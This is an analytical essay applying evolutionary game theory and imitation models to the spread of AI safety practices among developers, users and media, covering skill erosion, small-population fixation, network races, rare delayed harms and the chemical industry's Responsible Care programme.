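With q = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, more than 31% of users have to follow good media. If c doubles, so does the required share.

If a good outlet costs users 0.1, following it beats blind adoption only while more than about 18% of developers are unsafe. So users, as before, stop following good media after developers become safe, unsafe products return, and users start following good media again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried nearly 1.2 million starting mixtures, and 38.6% ended with no adoption and only unsafe products. In one setting, a population that began with 50% safe developers kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed. In simulations with 100 users and 50 developers that sometimes explored other strategies, populations could escape from the collapsed state.

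Here the media are fixed sources. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, make them a population with its own interests. Commentators gain reputation for a correct recommendation and lose it for a wrong one, and they can either investigate or guess. If nearly all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong)

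If commentators investigate developers, this condition makes safe products stable without a regulator's enforcement, as long as the income from adoption exceeds the cost of safety. If they investigate regulators, the two conditions from *Trust AI Regulation?* must also hold.

The model avoids cycles largely because a guess is wrong with the same probability however many developers are safe. But in an industry where 95% of products were safe, a commentator could call every product safe without checking and be right 95% of the time, so there would be almost no reward for investigating.

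The pizza story also shows the media at their most effective, because anyone could see the advice was wrong. A reporter would find it much harder to learn that a company had skipped a test.

### Copying a skill that has faded

In Lambiotte's (2026) *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, unlike in the models so far, a user who copies a strategy may not be able to carry it out as well as the person they copied. People do a task either with or without AI. Without AI, their payoff is their skill, s, which lies between 0 and 1. With AI, their payoff is a benefit, b, minus a deduction that grows with the number of AI users, because their work becomes more alike. The thresholds below leave out this deduction. Skill rises toward 1 with practice and falls toward 0 with reliance on AI.

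Suppose b is 0.6 and an AI user whose skill has faded to 0.1 meets a colleague who earns 0.9 without AI. Under Lambiotte's copying rule, the user stops using AI with probability 0.62. If they do, their earnings fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and at the default learning rate they need about four time units to get back to 0.6. They reconsider once per time unit on average, and at first they have a 70% chance of returning to AI whenever they meet an AI user. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), which presents the closely related model that Lambiotte builds on, describes this kind of imitation as blind to individual skill.

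The thresholds for adopting AI and for giving it up are therefore different. In a population of experts who all have a skill of 1, AI spreads only if b is above 1. In a population that relies on AI, somebody who stops using it starts with almost no skill. Working without AI spreads only if each such person wins over more than one AI user, on average, before going back. Lambiotte shows that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they hold out, exceeds b. At the default rates, b has to be below about 0.32. Between 0.32 and 1, a population can remain in either state. (If skills never faded, both thresholds would be 1.)

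The speed of relearning determines the return threshold, which rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. The speed of erosion affects neither threshold, but it does affect how easily a population tips. At b = 0.6, the tipping point falls from the default of 59% AI users to 48% if skills erode twice as fast.

A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte raises b from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and then returns it to 0.6. In these simulations people also choose at random 2% of the time, which narrows the range of b with two stable states to between 0.48 and 0.82. Every simulated population went back to working mostly without AI when the boost lasted 15 time units, but none did when it lasted 17. For people who reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. Someone who relied on AI throughout that time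 would have about 3% of their original skill left, so working without AI would no longer look attractive even after the benefit of AI returned to its original level.

Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on who has the skill. In one example, the skill of people working without AI had about three times as much influence on the outcome as the skill of AI users, which keeps fading until they switch to working without AI.

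Nobody has fitted the model to data, so the four-month figure is only an illustration. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people did worse without help after working with AI, but they caution that such short-term effects do not establish a lasting loss. If the deduction for similar work is large enough, the two stable states disappear and the population settles on partial use.

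Lambiotte's paper is about using AI and does not model checking. Treating unaided skill as the ability to check what an AI system produces goes beyond the paper, but it is a natural extension, since a programmer who can no longer write a piece of code will probably struggle to find the error in it. On that reading, reliance on AI raises the cost of checking. In *Trust or Check?*, raising that cost from 0.5 to 1 turned recurring lapses in safety into a permanent collapse. A population could then move from recurring lapses to permanent collapse by trusting safe products for long enough, with no change in the products or the law.

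### What users are supposed to see

These models assume that users know more than they do in practice. In *Trust or Check?*, a check always reveals whether a product was safe. Discerning users see a regulator's record at no cost. Good media make mistakes, but they are equally accurate about all developers, and each user follows a single source. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for incidents being only partly visible.

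Users also have to see how their peers are doing, including the harm that unsafe products cause them. In *Trust or Check?*, an unsafe product is worth −0.8 a round, so blind users and anyone who might copy them notice the harm at once. A product worth 4 in nine rounds out of ten and −44 in the tenth would have the same average, but most people who looked at a blind user's latest result would see nothing wrong. If the harm fell on somebody else, as it does when a user passes on unchecked work, it would not appear in the user's payoff at all.

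## When not everyone can copy everyone

Most of the models so far assume a well-mixed population, and many treat it as very large. The developers of the most capable AI systems fit neither assumption. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety practices of just nine leading AI companies.

### A handful of developers

Among five developers, one change of policy moves the adoption share by 20 percentage points, so luck matters a great deal. Suppose one of N developers adopts a safety practice with a constant payoff advantage Δ, and all of them copy by the Fermi rule without exploring. Eventually either all of them follow the practice or none do. The chance that the single adopter converts everyone is the fixation probability, which Traulsen and colleagues derive as

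(1 − e^(−βΔ)) / (1 − e^(−NβΔ))

If β is 1 and Δ is −0.5, the next switch has a 38% chance of being an adoption and a 62% chance of being an abandonment, whatever the adoption share. To take over an industry of five, the practice has to grow from one follower to five before it falls to zero. The table shows how often that happens for this practice, for one that doesn't affect payoffs, and for one that raises them.

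| Developers | Δ = −0.5 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 43% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 11% | 40% |
| 100 | about 10^(−22) | 1% | 39% |

A costly practice therefore has a real chance of spreading to everyone among five developers, but essentially none among 100. If developers occasionally adopted or dropped the practice at random, and did each equally often, all the developers in an industry of five would follow it about 12% of the time, even though followers always earn less.

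The last column shows that a practice that benefits its adopters still fails more than half the time when a single developer starts it, because a couple of unlucky early switches are enough to end it. So if a small industry tries a safety practice once and drops it, that is weak evidence that the practice doesn't benefit its adopters.

Chance fluctuations in the adoption rate are inversely proportional to the square root of the population size. When half the population has adopted a practice and Δ = −0.5, adoption should fall by about 6 percentage points in the time it takes each member to reconsider once on average. The typical fluctuation over that time is about 22 points among five developers, 5 points in a population of 100, and 0.05 points among a million users.

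A lasting mixture is also impossible in a finite population without exploration. Traulsen and colleagues give an example with 20 members, in which the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture close to half cooperators. In the finite version everybody ends up cooperating about 2% of the time at β = 0.1, and everybody ends up defecting otherwise. It makes little difference whether 5 or 15 members cooperate at the start. (Reaching either end can take extremely long, so the mixture may still be what an observer sees.)

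A small population makes a costly practice more likely to spread by chance, but it can also lower the practice's payoff relative to the alternative. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, testing lowered a company's payoff by 1 compared with skipping. Among five companies the gap is 1.5, because a tester cannot be its own partner and so has one fewer tester among its possible partners than a skipper has. At β = 1, a lone tester's chance of converting the other four therefore falls from 1.2% to 0.2%.

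### AI races on networks

Developers also compete with some rivals and not others. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the AI race game on networks to see whether this matters. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and it races against each of its neighbours. It then compares its total winnings with those of a random neighbour and decides whether to copy that neighbour using the Fermi rule with β = 1. The strategies start out randomly distributed.

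They compared a well-mixed population of 100 with two kinds of network. In the first, a square lattice of 1,024 members, everyone has four neighbours. In the second, a scale-free network of 1,000 members, members also average four links, but a few, called hubs, have many times more. For each type of scale-free network, they ran 25 simulations on each of ten networks. The prize was 10,000, and the race took either 100 steps or a million.

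The lattice made almost no difference, whether each member had four neighbours or eight, so having developers copy only those near them is not enough to make unsafe behaviour less common. On scale-free networks, unsafe behaviour became markedly less common in almost all the conditions tested. In the short race, safe development appeared over a much wider range of disaster risks than in the mixed population, and the range was wider still when a member's neighbours tended to be neighbours of each other. The improvement was largest when the risk was high but not high enough for copying to favour safety in a mixed population. Unsafe development still prevailed at lower risks within the dilemma zone.

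Hubs help because their followers affect the hubs' earnings. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (Inaba and Akiyama, 2023) explains that cooperators around a hub raise each other's payoffs, while defectors exploit each other. The next table uses the payoffs from the earlier race example to show the size of this effect. It gives the total earnings per round of a hub with 30 rivals, at a disaster risk of 0.7.

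| | Half its rivals are safe | All its rivals have copied it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hub | 774 | 1,530 |
| Unsafe hub | 1,032 | 693 |

A small developer with two rivals earns about 100 at most, so a hub's rivals will probably copy it, whether the hub is safe or unsafe. The unsafe hub then loses a third of its income, while the safe hub's income doubles. When two such hubs later compare results, the safe one earns more.

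This mechanism depends on hubs earning more only because they run more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each member's total by its number of links, scale-free networks behaved much like the mixed population. In the example, the safe hub with half its rivals safe would then average 25.8 per race, less than the 34.4 of a small unsafe developer in the same position, so nobody would have a reason to copy the hub. The result therefore depends on whether developers judge a rival by its total profit or by its return on each product, and I know of no measurement that settles this.

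The outcome also depends on the starting mix of safe and unsafe developers. Inaba and Akiyama note that some studies starting with a single cooperator find that unequal networks can hinder cooperation, because the lone cooperator probably disappears before a cluster forms around it. A safe hub whose 30 rivals are all unsafe earns only 18 a round. New safety practices usually begin with one or a few developers, so the random starting mix in the simulations gives safety a better start than it would usually get.

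### A few committed hubs

Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some members permanently safe, whatever they earned, beginning with the most connected. In the short race at a disaster risk of 0.5, unsafe behaviour fell sharply once the hubs were safe. Adding members with fewer links reduced it much less. In the long race, one permanently safe member in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone safe in most runs, even in cases where developers would have earned more by taking risks. In a well-mixed population, making 10% of members permanently safe had very little effect on the others.

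These results suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential developers. But the simulated hubs stay safe whatever the payoff, which a company with investors may not be able to do. Paying the hubs or speeding them up improved the results only slightly more. The simulated hubs also sit among 1,000 developers, and an industry of nine has no close equivalent.

Hubs can help an unsafe practice spread as much as a safe one with the same advantage. On a star network, where every other member is linked only to a central hub, a constant relative advantage of r has the effect of r², according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*. A practice with a 10% advantage and a single initial adopter would take over a large star about 17% of the time, compared with 9% in a large population where everyone can copy everyone. These odds would be the same if the practice were skipping tests.

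### Competitors and role models

In these race simulations, members copy the same rivals they compete with, but real companies may also copy companies outside their market. A start-up that makes medical software, for example, might borrow OpenAI's release policy even though the two don't compete for customers.

Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, separated the two networks. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost for each partner, who receives a benefit. From time to time a random member gives up its strategy and takes one from its role models, favouring those with higher payoffs. When payoffs have only a weak effect on copying, a single cooperator does better than chance if

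benefit / cost > (partners × role models) / (people who are both)

If a person's four partners are also their four role models, cooperation is favoured only when its benefit is more than 4 times its cost. If only two people are in both groups of four, the benefit has to be more than 8 times the cost. If the groups don't overlap, cooperation is never favoured.

Copying makes people similar to their role models. A cooperator gains from this only if those who copy it are also the ones it plays with. If a developer's safety policy inspires companies in other markets, that does not ease the pressure from unsafe rivals in its own market.

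The exact formula holds only for this copying rule, and the result also depends on the game. In a snowdrift game, where it is best to do the opposite of the other player, cooperation can be favoured without any overlap. Inaba and Akiyama also found partial exceptions in simulations with 1,000 players. When players shared a common pot only with their neighbours but copied from further and further away, cooperation declined at first, then levelled off or partly recovered. It is safest not to apply a network result to AI races until somebody has mapped both who competes with whom and who copies whom.

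### A rival's payoff as a poor guide

Even a developer that watches the right rivals may learn little from them if their positions differ from its own. Suppose a market leader earns 5 with an expensive testing programme and would earn 4.8 without it, while a start-up earns 1 without the programme and would earn 0.7 with it. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, the start-up copies the leader with a probability of 98%, because it compares 5 with 1, and its earnings then fall to 0.7. If the start-up were running the tests and the leader had dropped them, it would be about as likely to copy the leader and drop them too.

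Besides differing in size, developers differ in how useful a safety practice is to them. An open-weight developer publishes the numbers that make up its model, so anyone can run a copy. Unlike a closed developer, which keeps its model on its own servers, it cannot monitor those copies or switch them off. Monitoring is therefore much less useful to it, while testing before release matters more because it cannot undo a release. This difference affects serious competitors, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight models as more competitive than ever. Han and colleagues add that open and proprietary models may coexist in different domains and price ranges, whereas most models of AI races assume a single winner.

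The law can also give different developers different payoffs. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented California's Senate Bill 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The bill has since passed and inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make. A large company that publishes its safety procedures may be avoiding a penalty that a start-up doesn't face.

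A sensible imitator would therefore copy only developers like itself, or look at how a rival's results changed after the rival adopted a practice. Both approaches leave fewer examples to learn from. Of nine leading companies, perhaps two or three are similar enough to any given one, which makes the problem of small numbers worse.

### Firms that think ahead

With so few competitors, a developer can also consider how the others will react to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm can advance its AI at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate γ with its rival's progress.

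Firms that race always advance at full speed, while firms that pace stay within what safety research can handle when they are level with each other. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous racing is.

| Effective hazard | What can last in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − γ) | Only racing |
| Between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

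In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, γ is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level would each get 0.40 from pacing and 0.345 from racing, relative to their current profit. But if a firm with a small lead slowed down while its rival raced regardless, it would get slightly less than if it had raced too. Neither firm can bring about pacing alone, but each may hold back if it expects the other to race in response to its own racing.

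Firms that merely copied the higher earner would race at every level of hazard, including levels at which firms that think ahead would not. The firm that is ahead always has the higher profit until disaster strikes, and the disaster ruins both firms equally, so it never affects a comparison between them. Imitators also could not learn from the disaster, because it ends the game.

A firm's position in the race also matters. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader may pause and wait for it. Each firm does what is best given its position, without copying the other. People in a laboratory race also responded to their position, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates.

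Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because racing in secret is more attractive if rivals see new capabilities only after a delay. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the values above imply that pacing fails once the delay exceeds about 0.6 time units. In that time, a racing firm's progress would more than triple its profit if its rival stood still.

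Public statements by the leading companies look more like foresight than copying. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Every such call depended on other companies stopping too, and none committed to moving first. No rival had paused and prospered, so the companies had no such example to copy. But a company gives up little by endorsing a conditional pause, and might do so without intending to pause under any conditions.

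The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and each other's payoffs, but real developers do not. The model also leaves open which equilibrium will occur between the thresholds. Habit or the example of others might determine that, so copying could still matter among firms that calculate. I still think the model is a better starting point than random copying for the few developers at the frontier.

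### Many users, few suppliers

A defender of the copying models can reply that they still suit deployers and users, who are far more numerous than developers. Stanford HAI puts AI adoption among organisations at 88%. An ordinary user who skips one check doesn't have to consider how millions of others will react. The lattice results also suggest that it may not matter much if people copy mainly their colleagues.

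But these users depend on a few suppliers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several competing firms that build on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The firms then negotiate their access fees, choose how much safety work to add and compete for customers. In this model, only the firms bear the costs of unsafe behaviour, although the provider's investment affects every firm.

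When a travel agency sees a competitor prosper without extra safety work, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the work can be skipped. The competitor may have been relying on their shared AI provider's investment in safety, and if the provider cuts that investment, both agencies are exposed at once. Customers of the same provider also cannot judge how safe it is by comparing their results with each other.

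Suppliers can also change the adoption share directly, for instance by changing a default setting, without any user copying another. Suppose three suppliers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of users, and each independently decides whether to adopt a safety practice for all its customers. Adoption then fluctuates as much as it would with 2.6 equally large decision-makers, however many users there are.

The reply therefore works best for choices that suppliers leave to their customers, such as how carefully to read an AI-written report before passing it on. For practices built into the product, the relevant population is again a few companies.

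## When costs and benefits cannot be seen

The copying rules in the earlier sections take payoffs as given, so copiers need to see what a practice costs and what it prevents. Developers see the cost of a safety test right away, in salaries and a later release date, but they often cannot see the benefit because it is an accident that did not happen.

Copiers can misjudge that benefit when the harm is rare, because most companies that skip the test suffer nothing while others are watching. They can also misjudge it when the harm is delayed, because careless companies get the savings before the losses. An observer who knew each company's full expected payoff, including future losses, would avoid both mistakes. But if the harm falls on people outside the company, even that observer would conclude, correctly, that skipping the test gives the company a higher payoff.

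When a safety practice is hidden, careless companies can pass for careful ones, so copiers mistake careless companies' results for the results of being careful. Customers also can't tell which companies to reward for being careful, which lowers the true payoff of safety.

### A loss once in a hundred periods

Suppose a safety practice costs 1 per period. A company that skips it saves the 1 but has a 1% chance each period of losing 200, an average loss of 2. Safety is therefore better by 1 per period on average. An observer who watches unsafe companies for 20 company-periods has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing no loss. The observer would have to watch for 69 company-periods to be more likely than not to see one.

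Each company now compares its latest result with that of a random peer. The table gives the resulting flows, leaving out their common factor of x(1 − x). In the last row, companies compare true average payoffs instead.

| Rule | Switches to safety | Switches away | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 0.276 | 0.724 | −0.448 |
| Always copy a better result | 0.010 | 0.990 | −0.980 |
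| Fermi, β = 1, true averages | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.462 |

The proportional rule moves adoption in the right direction. Payoffs span a range of 200, so a safe company that sees an unsafe peer do better by 1 copies it only 0.5% of the time, while an unsafe company that has just lost 200 almost always copies a safe peer. The net flow is exactly the true advantage divided by 200. But at that rate, adoption takes about 440 periods to rise from 50% to 90%, or 110 years if companies reconsider every quarter. Schlag shows that when the worst loss has no known limit, the only copying rules that never lower expected payoffs also never raise them.

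Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, adoption moves almost as fast as it would with perfect information, but in the wrong direction, falling from 90% to 10% in about ten periods. Because the rule saturates, a loss of 200 influences a copier barely more than a loss of 10 would, and it happens too rarely to outweigh the 99 periods in which the unsafe company looks better. Adoption moves in the right direction only if β is below about 0.019. At that level, a peer who earned 1 more is copied 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one who earned the same. Fontanari cites evidence that people in problem-solving experiments copy with some random error, as they do under the Fermi rule. Under a linear rule, such errors would still cancel out.

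Adoption would start to rise if Fermi copiers at β = 1 compared average results over about 39 periods. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2014), in *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks*, prove a related result for players who imitate success while random shocks disturb their payoffs. Inferior strategies die out when the shocks are small but can survive forever when they are large. If players instead compare cumulative payoffs, inferior strategies die out however large the shocks are.

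Another remedy is for people to copy others only after a bad result of their own. *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (2023) gives a case in which people who copy a better-paid peer only after earning nothing do better, as a group, than people who copy every better result. In the safety example, companies that copied only after a loss of 200 would move toward safety at a rate of 0.01, twice as fast as under the proportional rule. They would also move toward safety if the loss were only 50 and the practice weren't worth its cost, so this remedy is just a bias toward caution.

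### Harm that comes later, or to somebody else

Delayed losses cause a separate problem, even if copiers can see the average result of every company. Suppose losses surface 12 periods after the lapse that caused them, and 1% of companies drop the practice at the same time. For 12 periods, those companies look better off by 1. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, adoption falls from 99% to 28% before the first loss can appear.

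The first losses then look trivial. They occurred when 1% of companies were unsafe, but copiers see them averaged over the 72% that are unsafe now, which gives about 0.03 per company instead of 2. So the warning is weakest when the unsafe practice has spread fastest. Adoption recovers only after the unsafe share has levelled off and the losses have caught up with it.

Better information has no effect when the harm falls on outsiders. If outsiders bear more than half of the loss in the example, a company's own expected loss drops below 1 and Δ becomes negative, although the practice still prevents twice as much harm as it costs. Delay can create the same problem inside a company if the executives who skip a test expect to leave before the losses arrive.

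Sometimes the outsiders are competitors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry, rather than the individual firm, often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate. Because developers share this loss, it does not affect comparisons between them, just as the shared benefit in the public goods game does not affect comparisons between players.

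### What people do with small samples

People who learn from results tend to make the mistake in the example even when they have nobody to copy. In Barron and Erev's (2003) *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, participants chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons and saw what each choice paid. In one task, one button always paid $3, and the other had an 80% chance of paying $4 and otherwise paid nothing. Participants chose the gamble 63% of the time. When people in an older study read a description of the same odds and chose once, only 20% took the gamble.

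In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether repetition explained the difference. They gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half clicked buttons to see as many sample outcomes as they liked and then made one choice for real money. The problem closest to the safety example offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

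The samples were small, with a median of 15 clicks across both buttons. Across all the problems, 78% of the samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who saw too few losses took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes than to earlier ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

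Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to sampling error. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains it, whereas Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. This matters for AI safety because more data would correct sampling error but would not stop people from discounting rare harms.

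*On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (Erev, 2024) describes an experiment that supports Barron and Ursino. Participants chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. About half took the sure loss at first, but after five rounds of seeing the results, 65% took the gamble. Participants knew the odds from the start, so ignorance of the rare loss can't explain the shift. Erev also reports that rare outcomes had a delayed effect in similar experiments. People were least likely to make the choice a rare outcome favoured three rounds after it occurred, and most likely to make it 11 to 16 rounds after.

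Watching a peer can make people's choices worse. In *Observing others' behavior and risk taking in decisions from experience*, Yechiam, Druyan and Ert (2008) had 100 students make 400 choices each, some alone and some with a live view of another student's screen. In one task, the safe button always lost 2 units, while the risky one lost 1 unit 95% of the time and 30 units otherwise, so the safe button was better on average. The screen displayed these odds throughout. Students who could see a partner's choices and results chose the risky button more often. The effect was larger than in a task where the risky button lost 4 units half the time.

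Yechiam and colleagues give a plausible reason: somebody who has stopped taking a risk no longer sees how well it usually turns out, but is constantly reminded by a partner who keeps taking it. In their second study, 16 students watched somebody else and another 16 knew that somebody was watching them. The first group took more risks, so seeing somebody else's results seems to matter more than having an audience.

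This is the closest laboratory parallel to a developer that watches a rival skip its tests. But the evidence is weak, because only 20 students in each task could see a partner and the difference between the tasks barely reached significance on a one-sided test. The stakes were also only a few dollars. A company with lawyers and a risk department might be more careful, or it might make the same choice and record better reasons for it.

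### Failures that drop out of sight

Students in these experiments could see every outcome of the button they watched, but companies that learn from other companies see mainly those that have survived. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argues that this biased sample leads to false beliefs about good management, and that books and the business press add to the bias by focusing on successful companies.

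According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities. Risky strategies produce both very good and very bad results. If the firms with bad results disappear, risk-taking is correlated with success among those that remain.

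The safety example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a loss of 200 closes a company, and there are 100 safe and 100 unsafe companies at the start. After 50 periods, about 60 of the unsafe companies survive, and each has earned 50 more than every safe company. The complete records of all the companies still in business contain no losses. Neither a larger sample nor the proportional rule helps, because the failed companies are no longer there to copy anyone. The 60 most profitable companies are all unsafe, which fits a theme of Denrell's later research, that high and sustained performance may indicate risky and inefficient practices.

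How far this applies to AI depends on the failure. A start-up that closes after a security breach may leave little trace, and an incident inside a company may never become public, but a catastrophic failure at a market leader would be widely reported. Denrell points out that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, so rivals might still blame the failure on bad management and keep the practice.

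Copying success stories can also make practices spread and then disappear even though their value hasn't changed. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) models business fads among firms that copy their most successful peers when they believe they are failing. A practice that does nothing can spread if a firm that uses it succeeds by luck. Its new users then get ordinary results, and those that see these results as failure drop it and copy another success story.

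In the safety example, a company that has just lost 200 in an accident has a strong reason to change, so it copies the most successful company. That company is also unsafe but has been lucky so far. As a result, the first company keeps the practice that caused its accident.

### Joining without improving

The American chemical industry provides a real case of a safety practice that outsiders could not observe. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s after a series of accidents, the worst of which killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no targets for emissions, companies assessed their own progress, and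 by the time of the first major study the association had expelled no members for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

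Members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it loses statistical significance when King and Lenox control for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox found no sign in any of their tests that joining made companies improve faster.

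The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention toward the companies that hadn't joined. They call such a programme a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike that would otherwise have responded differently to public pressure.

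A company looking to its peers could see which firms had joined, but could not easily see which had changed how they ran their plants. Membership in the study rose from 130 firms to 160, so an adoption share based on membership would have risen whether or not the plants changed their practices. King and Lenox leave open whether firms joined by copying others or by weighing the costs and benefits, so their study is better evidence about hidden practices than about imitation.

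In the replicator equation, suppose that membership brings a reputation worth g and that real precautions cost c. Members receive g whether or not they take the precautions, so their payoffs differ only by c, less whatever the precautions save the company directly. A better reputation for the programme therefore attracts more members without giving any of them more reason to take the precautions.

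King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which had a government regulator behind it and which another researcher, Joseph Rees, judged highly successful. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. Its representative replied in Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a security programme with third-party verification was now mandatory. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. AI developers that publish safety policies are in a similar position to Responsible Care's early members, to the extent that rivals can read a policy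 but cannot judge the safeguards behind it.

### When copying adds information

*Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows that copying can also spread knowledge. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something whose value is fixed at either high or low. A few know the value. Some people have low costs and adopt regardless. The rest have high costs and adopt only if they are confident enough that the value is high. Everyone sees how many of the last few people adopted, but not why.

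Suppose 20% of people know the value, half have high costs, and each person sees the last three decisions. Before looking, an uninformed person thinks high and low value are equally likely. Seeing three adoptions in a row raises the probability of high value to 63% if uninformed people with high costs never copy, and to 71% if they always copy three adoptions in a row.

The reason is that copying makes runs of adoption longer. Someone who sees three adoptions may be looking at the end of a run of thirty. A long run has probably included several informed people with high costs, any of whom would have ended it by not adopting if the value were low. So a person who needs to be two-thirds sure that the value is high should copy only if others do. Both copying and not copying can persist as patterns, and Antić and Pei prove that the pattern with more copying leaves everybody at least as well off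 as the other.

The result holds only under several conditions. Each person has to see at least two earlier decisions, because the effect disappears with only one. Some people have to be informed, and observers must not know how long a run has lasted. It also helps if everyone already knows that the option exists. If people learn of it only from earlier adopters or from private information, more copying can make a run less informative. This happens when most people have low costs and few are informed. The option's value also has to stay the same or change slowly, a condition that is hard to meet for a safety test for AI models.

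The people in this model also copy with much more sophistication than people who follow the Fermi rule. They know how common informed people are, and they reason about what a run of choices implies instead of reacting to the latest payoff. So the model's results are no reason to trust Fermi copiers who face rare losses.

The model could still describe a small group of developers deciding whether to adopt a new test, if some of them knew its value from incidents inside their own companies. If nobody has had such an incident, the others have nothing to learn by watching. Even informed developers know only whether adoption benefits the adopter. If skipping a test is profitable because strangers bear the harm, then the more developers skip it, the stronger the evidence of that profit, but observers learn nothing about the harm. The observers also have to see real adoption. In a programme like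 the early Responsible Care, they would see only how many companies had signed up.

### What reports and audits would change

Incident reports and audits affect different terms of the equation. Let H be the expected harm per period that a practice prevents, s the share of it that would fall on the company itself, and q the share of those private losses that copiers find out about. As before, c is the cost of the practice and g the value of a good reputation, and a is the chance in each period that an audit exposes a company which only pretends to follow the practice and so costs it g. Copiers who compare average results then see

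Δ = qsH + ag − c

In the safety example, H is 2 and c is 1, so without audits the safety practice spreads only if q times s is more than 0.5. If companies bear 70% of the harm and copiers find out about 70% of that, the product is 0.49 and the practice declines.

Incident reports raise q but do not change s, so when most of the harm falls on outsiders, even a complete public record of accidents would only confirm that companies do better by skipping the practice. Changing that requires legal liability or some other way of making companies pay for the harm they cause.

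Reports also let copiers use everyone's experience instead of one peer's latest result. Under the Fermi rule at β = 1, about half of all decisions would have to rest on the pooled average before adoption stopped falling. A list of accidents is not enough to calculate that average, which also requires a record of how many companies skipped the practice without an accident and which of the companies with accidents had followed it.

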